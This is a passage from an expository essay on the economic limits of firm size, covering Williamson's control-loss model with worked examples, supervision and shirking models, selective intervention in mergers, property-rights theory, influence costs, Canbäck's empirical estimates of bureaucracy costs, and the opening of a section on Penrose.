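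Under other assumptions, the gain in Indian firm size ranged from about 0.6 to 6.5 percent. These gains are tiny compared with the difference in the table, where the average American plant is 16 times as large as the average Indian one. The model does not cover part of that difference, since American plants start out about five and a half times as large. Even so, a shortage of managerial time looks like a minor reason why the average Indian firm is small. It may matter much more for the few firms that could become large.

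Indian survey data fit the idea that family managers substitute for trusted outsiders. Akcigit and colleagues compared states by the share of people who say that most others can be trusted. They estimate that a business whose owner has a 10 percent larger household has about 5.5 percent more employees in a state where that share is 20 percent, but only about 1.5 percent more where it is 50 percent. The estimate of how trust changes the link is imprecise. Family size may also matter for another reason, because a large household supplies cheap workers as well as managers.

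### Can delegation multiply the top?

In Akcigit and colleagues' model, delegation removes the limit that Lucas assumed. This follows from their assumption that an outside manager's work is a perfect substitute for the owner's, apart from a loss of efficiency, so enough managers can always make up for an owner's lack of time. Kaldor denied that this is true of coordination, and the model's results can't show whether he was right.

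Garicano's arithmetic suggests that the disagreement depends on what share of problems each level of managers can solve. If the manager with 20 workers who pass up 10 percent of their problems can solve nine-tenths of those, only 1 percent of all problems reach her own boss. The boss can then look after 200 workers through ten such managers. Another level on the same terms takes the firm to 2,000 workers, while the number of managers per 100 workers rises only from 5 to about 5.6. If each level keeps solving nine-tenths of the problems it receives, the firm can grow indefinitely with almost no further increase in managers per worker.

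Suppose that one problem in 10,000 needs the head of the firm because it involves comparing every part of the business. If each takes her half an hour, she can deal with the problems of at most 20,000 workers, and adding levels of management below her won't raise that limit. In a firm with Walmart's 2.1 million employees, she could deal with fewer than one problem in a million. Walmart operates at that size, so either very few problems need its chief executive or the company gets by without giving them much of his attention. Each new store is much like the last, which presumably keeps the number of such problems low.

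Some decisions at the top also take no longer in a large firm than in a small one. Choosing which product to drop may take a week whether the firm employs 100 people or 100,000. Rosen (1982), in *Authority, Control, and the Distribution of Earnings*, used this kind of advantage to explain why the best managers end up in charge of disproportionately large firms. In his model, a talented person at the top makes everyone down the chain of command more productive. Such people remain scarce, but a hierarchy lets their talent benefit many more workers than they have time to supervise themselves.

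Kaldor's premise therefore looks too strong as a claim about management in general. Firms can expand supervision and routine problem-solving, and the largest ones have. The premise may still hold for decisions that require comparing everything the firm does, but nobody seems to have measured how many such decisions there are or how fast they increase with firm size. Delegation also has drawbacks, since new managers take time to earn an owner's trust and the head of a large firm has to rely on reports that have passed through several people.

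## Loss of control across levels of hierarchy

Orders from the head of a large firm pass through as many people as reports to the head do, and some of their content is lost along the way. Williamson's *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967) bases a theory of firm size on this loss. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn's *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (2015) recounts that Williamson drew on the economist Kenneth Boulding, who thought that the heads of large, authoritarian organisations were likely to be "operating in purely imaginary worlds".

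Williamson gave two reasons why an extra level of management does harm. Information from the shop floor has to go through one more person, who may distort it. And an executive who was already fully busy also has to follow the added departments, so she knows less about each one. Her orders become vaguer for the same reasons. Williamson called the combined effect control loss. It occurs even if everyone in the firm wants the same thing, and conflicting goals make it worse.

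### The model

Suppose each manager supervises s people (the span of control) and the firm has n levels, with one person at the top and the production workers at the bottom. The second level has s people and the third has s², so there are s^(n−1) production workers.

Each subordinate carries out a fraction a of what the superior wanted, and a is below 1. These fractions multiply. If a is 0.9, the second level carries out 90 percent of the head's intentions, the third 81 percent and the fourth about 73 percent. Williamson assumed that output falls in the same proportion, so total output is

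(as)^(n−1)

Production workers earn a wage w, and pay rises by a factor b with each level up. Adding up the levels gives a wage bill very close to w s^n / (s − b). If the product sells for P a unit and materials cost r, the firm's net revenue is

(P − r)(as)^(n−1) − w s^n / (s − b)

For example, suppose the span is 10, pay rises by half at each level, and a is 0.9. A worker earns $50,000 a year and would produce $100,000 a year, after the cost of materials, if he did exactly what the head wanted.

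| Levels | Production workers | Intentions that survive | Wage bill per production worker | Net revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 10 | 90% | $57,500 | $0.3 million |
| 3 | 100 | 81% | $58,600 | $2.2 million |
| 4 | 1,000 | 73% | $58,800 | $14 million |
| 5 | 10,000 | 66% | $58,800 | $68 million |
| 6 | 100,000 | 59% | $58,800 | $23 million |
| 7 | 1 million | 53% | $58,800 | −$5.7 billion |

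This firm stops growing because each worker does less of what the head intended as levels are added. Managers' salaries are not the cause, since the wage bill per production worker hardly changes after the third level. With seven levels, a worker costs $58,800 and produces about $53,100.

To find the best number of levels, treat n as continuous and set the derivative of net revenue to zero:

(P − r)(as)^(n−1) ln(as) = w s^n ln(s) / (s − b)

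Rearranging gives

a^(n−1) = [w / (P − r)] × [s / (s − b)] × [ln(s) / ln(as)]

The left side is the share of the head's intentions that reaches the bottom. If R stands for the right side, the best number of levels is

n* = 1 + ln(R) / ln(a)

In the example, R is 0.5 × 1.176 × 1.048, or about 0.616. The firm should therefore stop growing when about 62 percent of the head's intentions survive. At a loss of 10 percent per link, that takes about 4.6 links, which means 5.6 levels, 39,000 production workers and a net revenue of $110 million. (No firm has six-tenths of a level, but some of its branches can be deeper than others.)

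### A small gain in accuracy makes a huge firm

If each link in the hierarchy loses 5 percent of control instead of 10, the best firm size rises from 39,000 workers to 8 billion, more than twice the world's labour force.

| Intentions carried out at each link | Best number of levels | Production workers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 2.9 | 83 |
| 85% | 3.8 | 650 |
| 90% | 5.6 | 39,000 |
| 92.5% | 7.4 | 2.3 million |
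| 95% | 10.9 | 8 billion |

In every row, the firm should stop growing once roughly 40 percent of the head's intentions are lost. Halving the loss per link about doubles the number of links the firm can have before that point, and since each link multiplies the workforce by ten, this roughly squares the size of the firm. A wider span has a similar effect. With a at 0.9, if each manager could supervise 20 people instead of ten, the best size would rise from 39,000 to about 14 million.

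A firm with Walmart's 2.1 million employees would fit the example if a were about 0.924. But a slightly different a would fit a firm a tenth or ten times as large, and nobody can measure a that precisely. If a is 0.95 or higher, something else must stop the firm first, such as a lack of customers, slow growth or early failure. The same arithmetic applies to any technology that carries orders more accurately. Klein and Wieczorek (2026), who run a company that builds infrastructure for AI agents, accept in *The Headless Firm* that AI which automates monitoring and reporting would by itself support larger firms. But they expect cheaper outside specialists to outweigh this effect in fast-changing fields.

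Real hierarchies are not absurdly far from these numbers. Canbäck's *Bureaucratic Limits of Firm Size* reported in the early 2000s that no American firm had more than ten levels. But if every manager in a ten-level firm supervised ten people, the firm would have a billion production workers, so the firms with the most levels must have much narrower spans.

A narrower span has an advantage that the basic model leaves out, which is that a manager with fewer subordinates can give each of them more attention. Mookherjee (2009), in *Incentives in Hierarchies*, describes Williamson's extended version, in which

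a = exp(−k s²)

If k is such that a span of 10 gives an a of 0.9, a span of 5 gives 0.974. With the narrower span, a firm of 10,000 workers would need almost six links instead of four, and 86 percent of the head's intentions would survive instead of 66, but managers' pay would rise from 18 to 43 percent of production wages. In this version, larger firms have more levels and narrower spans, though Mookherjee notes that this result seems to depend on the formula for a. Using one span for the whole firm may be less of a simplification than it seems, because a constant span is optimal or nearly so for one standard class of management costs, according to *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), a survey of mathematical work on organisations.

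Williamson's more important assumption is that when part of a manager's intention fails to reach the workers, the same share of output is lost. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn point out that a bus company whose managers had lost control would still have buses on the road, because drivers like to drive. If a worker in the example produced 60 percent of his full output with no guidance at all, he would always produce a little more than the $58,800 he costs, and the firm could grow without limit.

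### Evidence from owls and sales targets

Williamson's evidence that a is below 1 came from psychology. In serial reproduction experiments published in 1920 and 1932, Frederic Bartlett had people pass a story or an argument along a chain, each repeating what the last had told them. Names and numbers rarely survived more than a few retellings, and opinions turned into their opposites, yet people were often satisfied that they had passed on everything important. In one chain, eighteen people each copied the previous person's drawing, and the original owl became a recognisable cat.

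Later experiments agree with Bartlett. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn quote a 2014 paper by Roediger and colleagues, who concluded that in virtually every experiment they could find, more links in the chain led to a greater chance of error. The errors also seem to follow a pattern. *How can you capture cultural dynamics?* describes an experiment with a story in which some details fitted gender stereotypes and others contradicted them. People passed on the contradictory details in the first two retellings, but passed them on less often further down the chain. In a firm, news that managers don't expect may therefore be the most likely to disappear on the way up.

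Unlike Bartlett's subjects, firms can protect a message by writing it down or sending it by two routes. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study* reports that people transmitted information better after learning it once from each of two people than after learning it twice from the same person. An executive who reads both the plant manager's report and an auditor's has a similar advantage. Software may also garble messages less than people do, if the finding in the title of *Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story* carries over to business reports.

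Data from real organisations suggest that a depends on what the hierarchy transmits. *The Transmission of Control Through Organizational Hierarchy* used 2,363 questionnaires from 215 departments to compare two kinds of control. Output control, or measuring results, passed through three levels with relatively little loss. Behaviour control, or directing how people work, showed almost no consistency between levels, apparently because it depended on local conditions. Some of that inconsistency may be useful, since a manager who changes an order may be adapting it to her own department.

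A firm can therefore control some things well and others poorly. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn give the example of BP in the 2000s, before the Deepwater Horizon disaster, when its managers knew where the company made its profits but not how dangerous its operations were.

These studies make it hard to believe that a is exactly 1 for everything a firm does, but none of them measures a for a whole firm. The model is so sensitive to a that we can predict very little about where a firm will stop growing if we know only that a is below 1.

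### If nobody knows when the boss is watching

Williamson took *a* as given, and later economists tried to derive it from the incentives of managers and workers. In one of the first attempts, *Supervision, Loss of Control, and the Optimum Size of the Firm*, Calvo and Wellisz (1978) treated managers as supervisors whose job is to catch people who shirk. They found that if employees can't tell when someone is monitoring them, the height of the hierarchy does not limit the firm's size.

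A simplified version shows why. Suppose a worker produces $80,000 a year if he works, but would give up $10,000 to avoid the effort. His supervisor checks one subordinate at random, and anyone she catches shirking loses his wage. With four subordinates, each has a one-in-four chance of being checked, so a wage of $40,000 is just enough to deter shirking. After wages, the four workers bring in $160,000, more than a group of any other size would.

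Someone must also watch the supervisor. If she shirks, so do her workers, and the firm loses the $160,000. Because so much depends on her, the firm can afford to pay her well and check her less often. The best arrangement is a boss with eight supervisors who earn $80,000 each, which leaves $640,000 from 32 workers. An owner with 32 such bosses, each on $320,000, has $10.24 million left from 1,024 workers. The surplus per worker halves with each level, from $40,000 to $20,000 to $10,000, but the total keeps growing, so adding another level is always profitable. The example also shows why managers might earn more than workers who are just as able and work just as hard, another of Calvo and Wellisz's results.

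If employees can see the boss coming, they work only while she watches. A supervisor who watches one person at a time then gets one full-time worker's worth of work from her group, however large it is. These losses multiply from level to level, so the firm may have a maximum size.

Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn object that Calvo and Wellisz confuse control with effort. People who work hard can still do the wrong thing if they received garbled orders, and random checks for shirking won't fix that. This objection seems right. Calvo and Wellisz showed that shirking need not limit a firm, but Williamson's theory doesn't require anyone to shirk.

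Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn also say that a four-page reply, *A Note on Loss of Control and the Optimum Size* (Camacho and White, 1981), refuted the model mathematically. That verdict looks too strong, because later surveys still use the model. *On Control Losses in Hierarchies* (1996) notes that a firm in a pure supervision model may well show no loss of control as it grows, and Mookherjee treats Calvo and Wellisz as the starting point for research on supervision. He adds that nobody has yet fully derived Williamson's assumptions from incentives.

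### Can a firm correct its errors?

Marris and Mueller questioned the garbling itself in 1980. In their model, as van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn report it, each level receives

β × (the message from the level above) + a new error

Marris and Mueller argued that effective monitoring could keep β below 1, and concluded that organisations could grow indefinitely without losing efficiency. A β below 1 does stop errors from piling up, because each link shrinks the errors from earlier links, but it also shrinks the original message by the same factor. With β at 0.9, only about 35 percent of an instruction remains after ten links, so this equation alone doesn't show that firms can grow indefinitely without losing efficiency.

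Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject the model on other grounds. They argue that no copy can be more faithful than the original, and they dispute Marris and Mueller's claim that errors add up linearly. If each link garbles 10 percent of what reaches it correctly, they reason, the losses must compound. This second objection matters little for firm size, because linear errors would cause greater losses in large firms. Five links that each lose 10 percent of the original message leave 50 percent of it, while five that each lose 10 percent of what they receive leave 59 percent.

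The more important disagreement is over whether anyone corrects the errors. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn assume that a garbled instruction is never corrected before it reaches the worker. Yet firms employ auditors and inspectors partly to find such errors. If checks caught and corrected half of the errors at each link, a would rise from 0.90 to 0.95, which would increase the firm's size in the earlier example from 39,000 workers to 8 billion. A firm's maximum size may therefore depend mainly on how cheaply it can check its own messages.

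### Slow garbling and sudden collapse

Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn also simulated the effects of garbling over time between a superior and one honest, obedient subordinate. The superior's orders and questions are only as good as her information. The subordinate answers her questions as he understands them, and she bases her next questions on his answers. Every message picks up a little noise, but some routine data, such as cash figures, reaches her regardless of what she asks.

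In eight of ten runs, each lasting 100 decision periods, control collapsed suddenly and permanently at an unpredictable moment. The researchers extended the other two runs, and control collapsed in those too. They concluded that every organisation eventually becomes uncontrollable, even if nothing around it changes.

The collapse depends on raising the quality of the questions to the power of 1.2 when calculating the quality of the answers, which makes small gaps in quality grow. In an earlier version, the quality of the answers was proportional to the quality of the questions, and control varied but never broke down. The researchers changed this because they considered it unrealistic. If quality starts at 95 percent and nothing else goes wrong, it falls to about 73 percent after ten rounds of questions and 14 percent after twenty. With a power of 1, it would stay at 95 percent. The routine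 data can make up for a very small gap, so control holds until bad luck makes the gap too large to close.

To justify the higher power, the researchers cite experiments in which people distorted a message more when it made less sense to them. These experiments support some amplification, but not the particular figure or the assumption that a superior whose picture of the firm is mostly wrong never notices or goes to look. The researchers acknowledge that the simulation proves nothing by itself, and that nobody can directly falsify a prediction of eventual failure that gives no date. If they are right, loss of control limits how long a firm survives as well as how large it gets.

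### The multidivisional firm

Large companies found a practical way to reduce control loss decades before Williamson wrote down his model. Many had one department that made all the products, another that sold them all, and so on, and only the people at the top could see how the parts fitted together. In *Microanalytic Business History*, Williamson recalls learning from the historian Alfred Chandler's *Strategy and Structure* how this arrangement had broken down. As firms grew, top managers could no longer handle the number and complexity of decisions, and department heads pursued their own aims at the expense of the whole.

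The remedy, which Williamson credits to du Pont and Sloan, was the multidivisional firm. It consists of semi-autonomous divisions, each responsible for a product, brand or region and usually for its own profit. In a general office above them, senior executives and a large financial staff monitor the divisions, decide which ones get money and plan for the long term. Chandler thought this structure succeeded because it freed those executives from routine operations and gave them time to think about the firm as a whole. A holding company also has divisions, but its head office is too small to do much monitoring or planning.

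In Williamson's model, the change means that orders about daily work start with the head of a division and so pass through fewer people. The general office also receives mostly profit figures, which measure output, and control based on output passed through three levels with little loss. Suppose that in the earlier example the link between the general office and the divisions preserves 98 percent of the intentions of the firm's head instead of 90. The six-level firm with 100,000 workers would then preserve 64 percent of those intentions overall instead of 59, and its net revenue would rise from $23 million to about $550 million.

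The 98 percent figure is invented, but the example shows how much a large firm could gain by improving a single link. To keep that gain, the general office has to stay out of the divisions' daily work, because every detailed order has to pass through every level of the hierarchy again.

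## Why a large firm cannot simply leave its divisions alone

If a general office avoids most control loss by staying out of its divisions' daily work, a company could apparently keep adding divisions forever. Williamson (1985) posed this as a puzzle in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*.

Suppose a company buys one of its suppliers. It could tell the supplier to carry on exactly as before, so that together they earn what they used to earn apart. It could then step in only where that brings a net gain, for example to settle an argument over a changed design. If the two businesses were worth A and B on their own, the merged company is worth

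A + B + (the gains from every intervention that pays)

This can't be less than A + B, so a merger would never do harm and would sometimes help. The same would be true of each further merger, until one firm owned everything. Williamson used the term "selective intervention" for the policy of leaving divisions alone except where intervening would help.

Williamson (2009), in *The limits of firms*, a reprint from the same book, argues that a firm that takes over a supplier need not lose any cost advantage the supplier had from serving many customers. The new owner can tell the supplier to go on serving its other customers.

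The premise that fails is that the supplier would carry on as before. A is what the supplier was worth when its manager had certain reasons to work hard and look after the machines, and the merger changes those reasons. The parent can promise to change nothing, but the manager has no way of holding it to that. (AI copies that shared one goal might not need such a promise.)

### An owner becomes an employee

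Williamson's main case is a firm that buys a supplier run by its owner. Before the sale, the owner keeps whatever is left after costs, which Williamson calls a high-powered incentive. To preserve that incentive, the buyer might let her keep collecting her division's profits. *Is Selective Intervention Really "Impossible"?* (Foss, 2006) summarises two reasons why this goes wrong.

One problem with leaving an acquired division alone is that its former owner, now its manager, no longer owns the machines. Suppose skipping maintenance saves $100,000 this year but reduces the machines' value by $300,000. She would lose $200,000 by skipping it if she still owned them, but as a manager who collects the division's profits, she gains $100,000 and the parent bears the loss in value. The parent can send inspectors, but wear and tear is expensive to measure.

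The other is that the parent now controls the accounts. Suppose the division makes 100,000 parts a year for $10 each and sells them to the rest of the company for $12, which gives it a profit of $200,000. If head office cuts this internal price (the transfer price) to $10.50, the division's profit falls to $50,000. The company as a whole earns the same as before, but the manager has lost three-quarters of her income. Charging her division for a larger share of head office's costs would have the same effect. A buyer could offer a low price for her company, promise her a generous income afterwards, and then reduce that income in these ways.

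An independent supplier in this position could sue for breach of contract or take its machines and find another customer. A division manager can't take the machines, and courts rarely intervene in how a company runs its divisions, so she has to trust the people who would gain from breaking the promise. Promises to reward her inventions in full, or to leave her promotion prospects as they were, are no easier to enforce.

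Factories in New England tried to keep high-powered incentives inside the firm around 1900. Under a system called inside contracting, the company provided the floor space, machinery and raw materials, and a contractor hired the workers and received a negotiated price for each piece. As Williamson tells it, contractors neglected the equipment. Because they paid for labour and the company paid for materials, they preferred inventions that saved labour to ones that saved materials. They also held back improvements until they had renewed their contracts, presumably so that the company couldn't use the lower costs to bargain down the price. The system eventually died out, though Williamson only presumes that these problems were the cause.

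The usual solution is to pay the division's manager a salary. A salaried manager has no reason to wear out the machines, and nobody can cut her pay by adjusting a transfer price. But she also has less reason to make an extra effort. If an independent supplier's research project fails, the supplier bears nearly all of the loss, whereas a division can expect the parent to share it. Bonuses for good ideas replace only part of what an owner would earn. In 1983, Eastman Kodak paid its employees $3.6 million for suggestions that it estimated had saved $16 million, so the employees received less than a quarter of the savings.

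Weak incentives should do the most damage in research and development, because the work is hard to supervise and success depends on several people at once. Canbäck and colleagues collect some evidence of this. In one study, firms with more than 5,000 employees spent over twice as much per patent as smaller ones. In another, Todd Zenger found that small Silicon Valley firms attracted better engineers than large ones and tied their pay more closely to performance. Patents are a crude measure, since large firms may take on more expensive projects or patent less of what they find, but Zenger's result is about the incentives themselves.

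### Who invests when contracts have gaps

A parent that never cheats or meddles can still lose something by taking over a supplier. The economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart explained why in 1986, and Hart and John Moore extended the theory in 1990. In their theory, every contract leaves gaps, and whoever owns an asset decides how to use it in the cases the contract doesn't cover. If people could write complete contracts, this right wouldn't matter, and Hart later observed that the theory would then be "consistent with there being one huge firm in the world", whose divisions were linked by ideal incentive contracts.

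Foss and Klein (2005), in *The Theory of the Firm and Its Critics*, use a game to show how a gap in a contract can prevent a change that would benefit both sides. Two partners each earn 2 from their usual arrangement. Another arrangement would give the first partner 4 and the second 1, raising the total from 4 to 5. The first could pay the second anything between 1 and 2 to switch, and both would be better off. But if he pays in advance, she can keep the money and not switch, and if he promises to pay afterwards, he has no reason to pay once she has switched. Without a contract that a court can enforce, they may both stay at 2.

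A takeover can waste an investment in a similar way. Suppose a workshop manager can spend $600,000 of her own time and money learning a better process, which would save $1 million but would be useless without her know-how. Nobody can describe the process in advance well enough to put it in a contract, so she and her main customer will bargain over the saving once it exists.

If she owns the workshop and the bargaining fails, she can use the process for another customer and gain $600,000. A deal with her main customer adds $400,000, which they split equally, so she gets $800,000 and the investment is worth making. If the customer owns the workshop, she gains nothing when bargaining fails, so they split the whole $1 million equally. Her $500,000 is less than she would have spent, so she doesn't invest.

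Selling the workshop to the customer also has an advantage. Suppose he could spend $400,000 on redesigning his product around the workshop's parts, for a gain of $700,000. Suppose also that he too can secure 60 percent of the gain without a deal if he owns the workshop, and nothing if he doesn't. He redesigns the product only if he owns the workshop, because he then gets $560,000, whereas otherwise he would get $350,000, which is less than the redesign costs.

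| Owner of the workshop | Manager's investment | Customer's investment | Net gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manager | Made | Not made | $400,000 |
| Customer | Not made | Made | $300,000 |

With these numbers, the two firms should stay separate. If the customer's investment mattered more, they should merge. Neither arrangement achieves the $700,000 they would gain if both invested. A promise from the customer to leave the manager alone wouldn't help, because she still wouldn't have the right to take the workshop with her if she left.

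This theory explains the boundary between two firms better than the size of a whole firm. It does suggest why one person shouldn't own everything. An owner of a hundred workshops has a hundred managers who can't take their assets with them if they leave. For his ownership to be worthwhile, his own investments would have to be worth more than all of theirs, which becomes less likely as he buys businesses he knows less about. But the theory doesn't predict whether he reaches that limit at ten workshops or ten thousand.

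The theory also assumes that people are highly rational. In the example, the manager can't describe the new process to a court but knows to the dollar what she would get by bargaining over it. Foss and Klein report this objection from the economist David Kreps, who thought that contract theory assumes too much rationality. The objection weakens the exact figures more than the basic idea, which requires only that a manager have a rough sense that someone else will take much of the benefit.

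### Managers who never owned anything

Most large companies are already run by salaried managers and owned by thousands of shareholders. If one of them buys another, no owner becomes an employee, and the losses described so far have mostly happened already. Williamson admitted that this again raises the question of why all such companies don't merge into one.

Williamson thought that a merger would still have costs. Shareholders can judge a whole company's performance more easily than one division's, so a weak division attracts less of their attention than a weak company would. Head office can still skew a division's reported profits, and salaries usually follow those profits after a while. Bargaining hard with other firms helps a manager advance in an independent supplier, but a larger company is more likely to promote managers who get on with other departments. Williamson called these costs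 more speculative than those of separating ownership and control, and probably weaker.

In the late 1980s, the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts argued that once someone at the top can move money, jobs and people between divisions, the divisions have a reason to spend time trying to influence that person. They called the wasted effort, and the bad decisions that result, influence costs. An independent firm has no such boss to lobby, though it may lobby its bank or the government.

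A standard model of contests gives a rough idea of how much effort goes into lobbying. Suppose head office has a budget to give out that is worth $100,000 to the head of whichever division receives it, and each head's chance of winning equals her share of the total lobbying. With two divisions, each head puts in $25,000 worth of effort, for a total of $50,000. With ten, each puts in only $9,000 worth, but the total rises to $90,000. If the company has one such budget per division and every head competes for all of them, each head puts in $50,000 worth of effort with two divisions, $90,000 with ten and $99,000 with a hundred.

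In this example, the first few mergers add large influence costs and later ones add very little. So influence costs can explain why selective intervention isn't free, but not why a company with a hundred divisions doesn't buy another hundred. They would limit size more strictly if larger companies had more to hand out per division, or if the boss found it harder to tell good arguments from bad ones as the company grew.

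A company can discourage lobbying by limiting its own discretion, for instance by promoting people strictly by seniority or dividing the budget by a fixed formula. But then it loses the gains that justified the merger, because it can't move money to where it would do the most good.

Managers who want to protect their own jobs can also keep a bad division going. Suppose an outside supplier charges $90 for a part. The company's own plant can make it for $70 in wages and materials plus $30 for machines, so the company should buy from outside once the machines wear out. But the plant has six machines, each costing $5 per part, and they wear out one at a time. Whenever one fails, the plant's manager can point out that with a replacement the next part will cost only $75, because the company has already paid for the other five machines. Each replacement looks sensible, so the plant keeps spending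 $100 to make a part the company could buy for $90. Williamson expected such arguments to be common, because managers are reluctant to abolish their own jobs even if the company guarantees them new ones.

He also thought that companies forgive their own divisions too easily. A firm can drop an outside supplier of standard goods at the first sign of trouble, but when one of its own departments fails, it holds an inquiry and considers a second chance. Employees expect fair treatment, and some take advantage of it. This leniency is useful where the department has skills or equipment that the company couldn't easily replace, so it does harm mainly where the company could just as well have bought the work from outside.

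### Can a parent tie its own hands?

A parent that often buys companies has a reason to keep its promises, because the next seller will ask how the last one fared. Suppose cheating one manager brings in $1 million but adds $200,000 to the price of every later purchase. Ignoring interest, a parent that plans more than five further purchases loses by cheating. This incentive works only if outsiders can recognise a broken promise. If the parent cuts a transfer price, it may be cheating the division or following a fall in the market price, and a seller who has never seen the accounts can't tell which.

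If a written charter forbids all interference in the division, the parent gives up the gains that made the merger worthwhile. The charter could instead allow interference whenever it brings a net gain, but someone would have to decide when it does, and that would usually be the parent.

Google tried something like a charter. Peter Klein's *Google Tries Selective Intervention?* (2010) describes its policy of "autonomous units", which could operate like start-ups and needed almost no approval from headquarters. Google supplied legal services, office space and travel arrangements and left the rest to the units. Insiders doubted that the policy would last, and a reporter whom Klein quotes thought that big-company bureaucracy almost always creeps in. Klein gives no results, so the case shows only that Google's managers took the problem seriously.

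Tenneco, then the largest conglomerate in the United States, bought Houston Oil and Minerals in late 1980. Tenneco had almost 100,000 employees, while Houston had 1,200 and a reputation for aggressive oil exploration. Tenneco agreed to run Houston as an independent subsidiary and offered its explorers special salaries and bonuses. But the details took a long time to settle, and a Tenneco vice-president explained that the company had to "apply the same standard of compensation to everyone". By October 1981, Houston had lost 34 percent of its managers, 25 percent of its explorers and 19 percent of its production staff, and Tenneco could no longer keep it as a separate unit.

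Nobody at Tenneco seems to have planned to break the promise. The promise failed because employees elsewhere in the company would compare their pay with Houston's, and a reputation for honesty wouldn't have prevented that. Williamson doesn't report how many people would have left without the takeover. Some might have left anyway, because independent oil producers were offering explorers a share of any oil they found.

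Some companies avoid the problem by buying only a small stake. General Motors bought 11 percent of Teknowledge, an artificial intelligence company, in 1984 and said that buying it outright would "kill the goose that laid the golden egg". By one count that Williamson cites, the number of such arrangements between large and small companies rose from 30 in 1980 to 140 in 1983.

A parent firm may persuade a division's managers that it will leave them alone but fail to persuade customers. In *Another Cost of Selective Intervention*, Klein (2006) points out that Molson Coors, a very large brewer, took care to hide that it made Blue Moon, which it marketed to people who like small breweries. He takes this as a sign that customers don't believe a large parent will leave a small brand alone. But customers may simply dislike large companies, in which case the example has little to do with interference.

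Foss's more basic objection is that promises between independent firms are hard to enforce too. Courts are slow and sometimes corrupt, and a supplier with specialised equipment is open to hold-up. The claim that selective intervention is impossible therefore proves little until one compares a parent's broken promises with a trading partner's. Foss suggests that where courts are weak, promises may be kept better within firms than between them, and that vertical integration (firms owning their suppliers or distributors) should be common there. He also notes that Williamson's main examples all show the cost of merging, but only some show the cost of intervening afterwards.

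This seems right, and it means that a large firm can leave its divisions alone to some degree. The history of the multidivisional firm is consistent with this. Canbäck and colleagues cite a count showing that the share of the largest American manufacturers organised in divisions rose from zero in 1919 to 84 percent in 1979. They also cite a study of petrochemical firms between 1955 and 1968, in which the return on shareholders' equity was about two percentage points higher at divisional firms than at centralised ones. Companies chose their own structure, so better management may explain part of the difference. The study also compares divisional firms only with centralised ones, so it doesn't show that a division does as well as it would as an independent company.

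### Measuring the cost of bureaucracy

*Diseconomies of Scale in Large Corporations* (Canbäck, 2004) is the most direct attempt to measure these disadvantages of size across many firms. It tests four that Williamson listed in 1975, using data on 784 American manufacturers with sales above $500 million in 1998. Two of them, weak incentives and communication distortion, have come up already. The others are alienation, in which employees of a large firm can't see what their work is for, and insularity, in which senior managers lose touch with their staff and become less accountable to shareholders.

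None of these appears in a company's accounts, so Canbäck used substitutes. He reasoned that firms have to pay alienated workers more, that old firms with long-serving executives are more insular, and that incentive problems are worst where research is a large part of the work. He then estimated how each measure related to five-year growth and to profitability, defined as return on equity minus the cost of equity. The table gives the estimates from the full model that Canbäck and colleagues published in 2006, which also controls for economies of scale, organisation in divisions and specialisation.

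| Disadvantage | Measure | Effect on growth | Effect on profitability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alienation | Labour cost per employee | −0.14 | −0.09 |
| Insularity | Age of company, executives' years of service | −0.61 | −0.47 |
| Weak incentives | Research spending as a share of sales | −0.06 | −0.37 |
| Communication distortion | Levels of hierarchy | +0.09 | −0.16 |

The estimates are in standard deviations, so −0.61 means that a firm one standard deviation more insular than average tended to grow 0.61 standard deviations more slowly. Only two of the eight estimates, the effects of insularity on growth and of weak incentives on profitability, are clearly different from zero. Economies of scale, by contrast, had a positive effect on profitability (+0.48). Canbäck and colleagues also fitted a simpler model without most of the weak links, and more of the remaining effects then passed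 the usual tests. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they had used the same data to decide which links to drop.

Canbäck estimated that without any of the four disadvantages, the 100 largest firms would have grown about 4 percentage points faster a year, and their profitability would have been about half a percentage point higher. Their combined market value might have been $5.4 trillion instead of $4.8 trillion. He called this a crude estimate that shows only orders of magnitude.

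Some of the data behind it are sparse. Canbäck could find or estimate labour costs for only 146 of the 784 firms, and only 52 of those were actual 1998 figures. He knew the number of levels of hierarchy for 386 firms, but most were within one level of the 7.9 average, so there was little variation from which to measure an effect. The number of levels also follows the number of employees so closely that it is hard to separate communication problems from other effects of size.

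Most of the measures could plausibly reflect something else. High labour costs may reflect skilled workers. Old companies tend to be in mature industries, which grow slowly regardless of management, and Canbäck didn't adjust for industry in the full model. American firms deduct research spending from profits immediately, though the income arrives years later, so heavy research can lower reported profitability even if every researcher is highly motivated. Research spending as a share of sales also had no relation to firm size across the whole sample, which casts doubt on it as a measure of something that size is supposed to cause.

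Insularity has the largest effects, but its link with profitability depends on how the model accounts for firm survival. In an early version of the model, more insular firms were more profitable, with an effect of +0.26. Canbäck argued that old firms look profitable because the unprofitable ones did not survive, and he added a separate link from age to profitability to allow for this. The full model, which includes that link, gives −0.47. His reasoning is sensible, but he can't confirm it with a sample containing only firms alive in 1998.

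A larger difficulty is that the study compares large firms with each other, whereas Williamson's puzzle concerns the same business inside and outside a parent company. *Limits of Firm Size* (Canbäck, 1997), an earlier survey of the theory, lists poorly used equipment and unrealistic transfer prices among the consequences that Williamson predicted, but the later tests measure neither. To measure the harm done by a broken promise, researchers would need to follow similar suppliers, some of which a larger company had bought for reasons unrelated to their prospects, and compare what happened to their maintenance, inventions and staff. Canbäck also wondered why information should degrade more on its way through a firm than over a similar distance in a market.

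The results do fit the view that bureaucracy burdens large firms, and they suggest that it slows growth more than it reduces profits. Canbäck saw this as support for Penrose's view that firms are limited in how fast they can grow rather than in how large they can become.

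## Penrose: a limit on the speed of growth

Penrose came to this view partly by watching a company from the inside. She spent the summer of 1954 at the Hercules Powder Company, an American chemicals maker, as Langlois (2024) recounts in *Edith Penrose*. Economists were then mostly asking what the best size for a firm was, but the executives she talked to worried more about the strain of growing. In a 1984 lecture, which Michie and Oughton (2024) quote in *Edith Penrose’s influence on economic analysis, strategic management and political economy*, she recalled wanting to know whether "something inherent in the very nature of any firm" limited its rate of growth.

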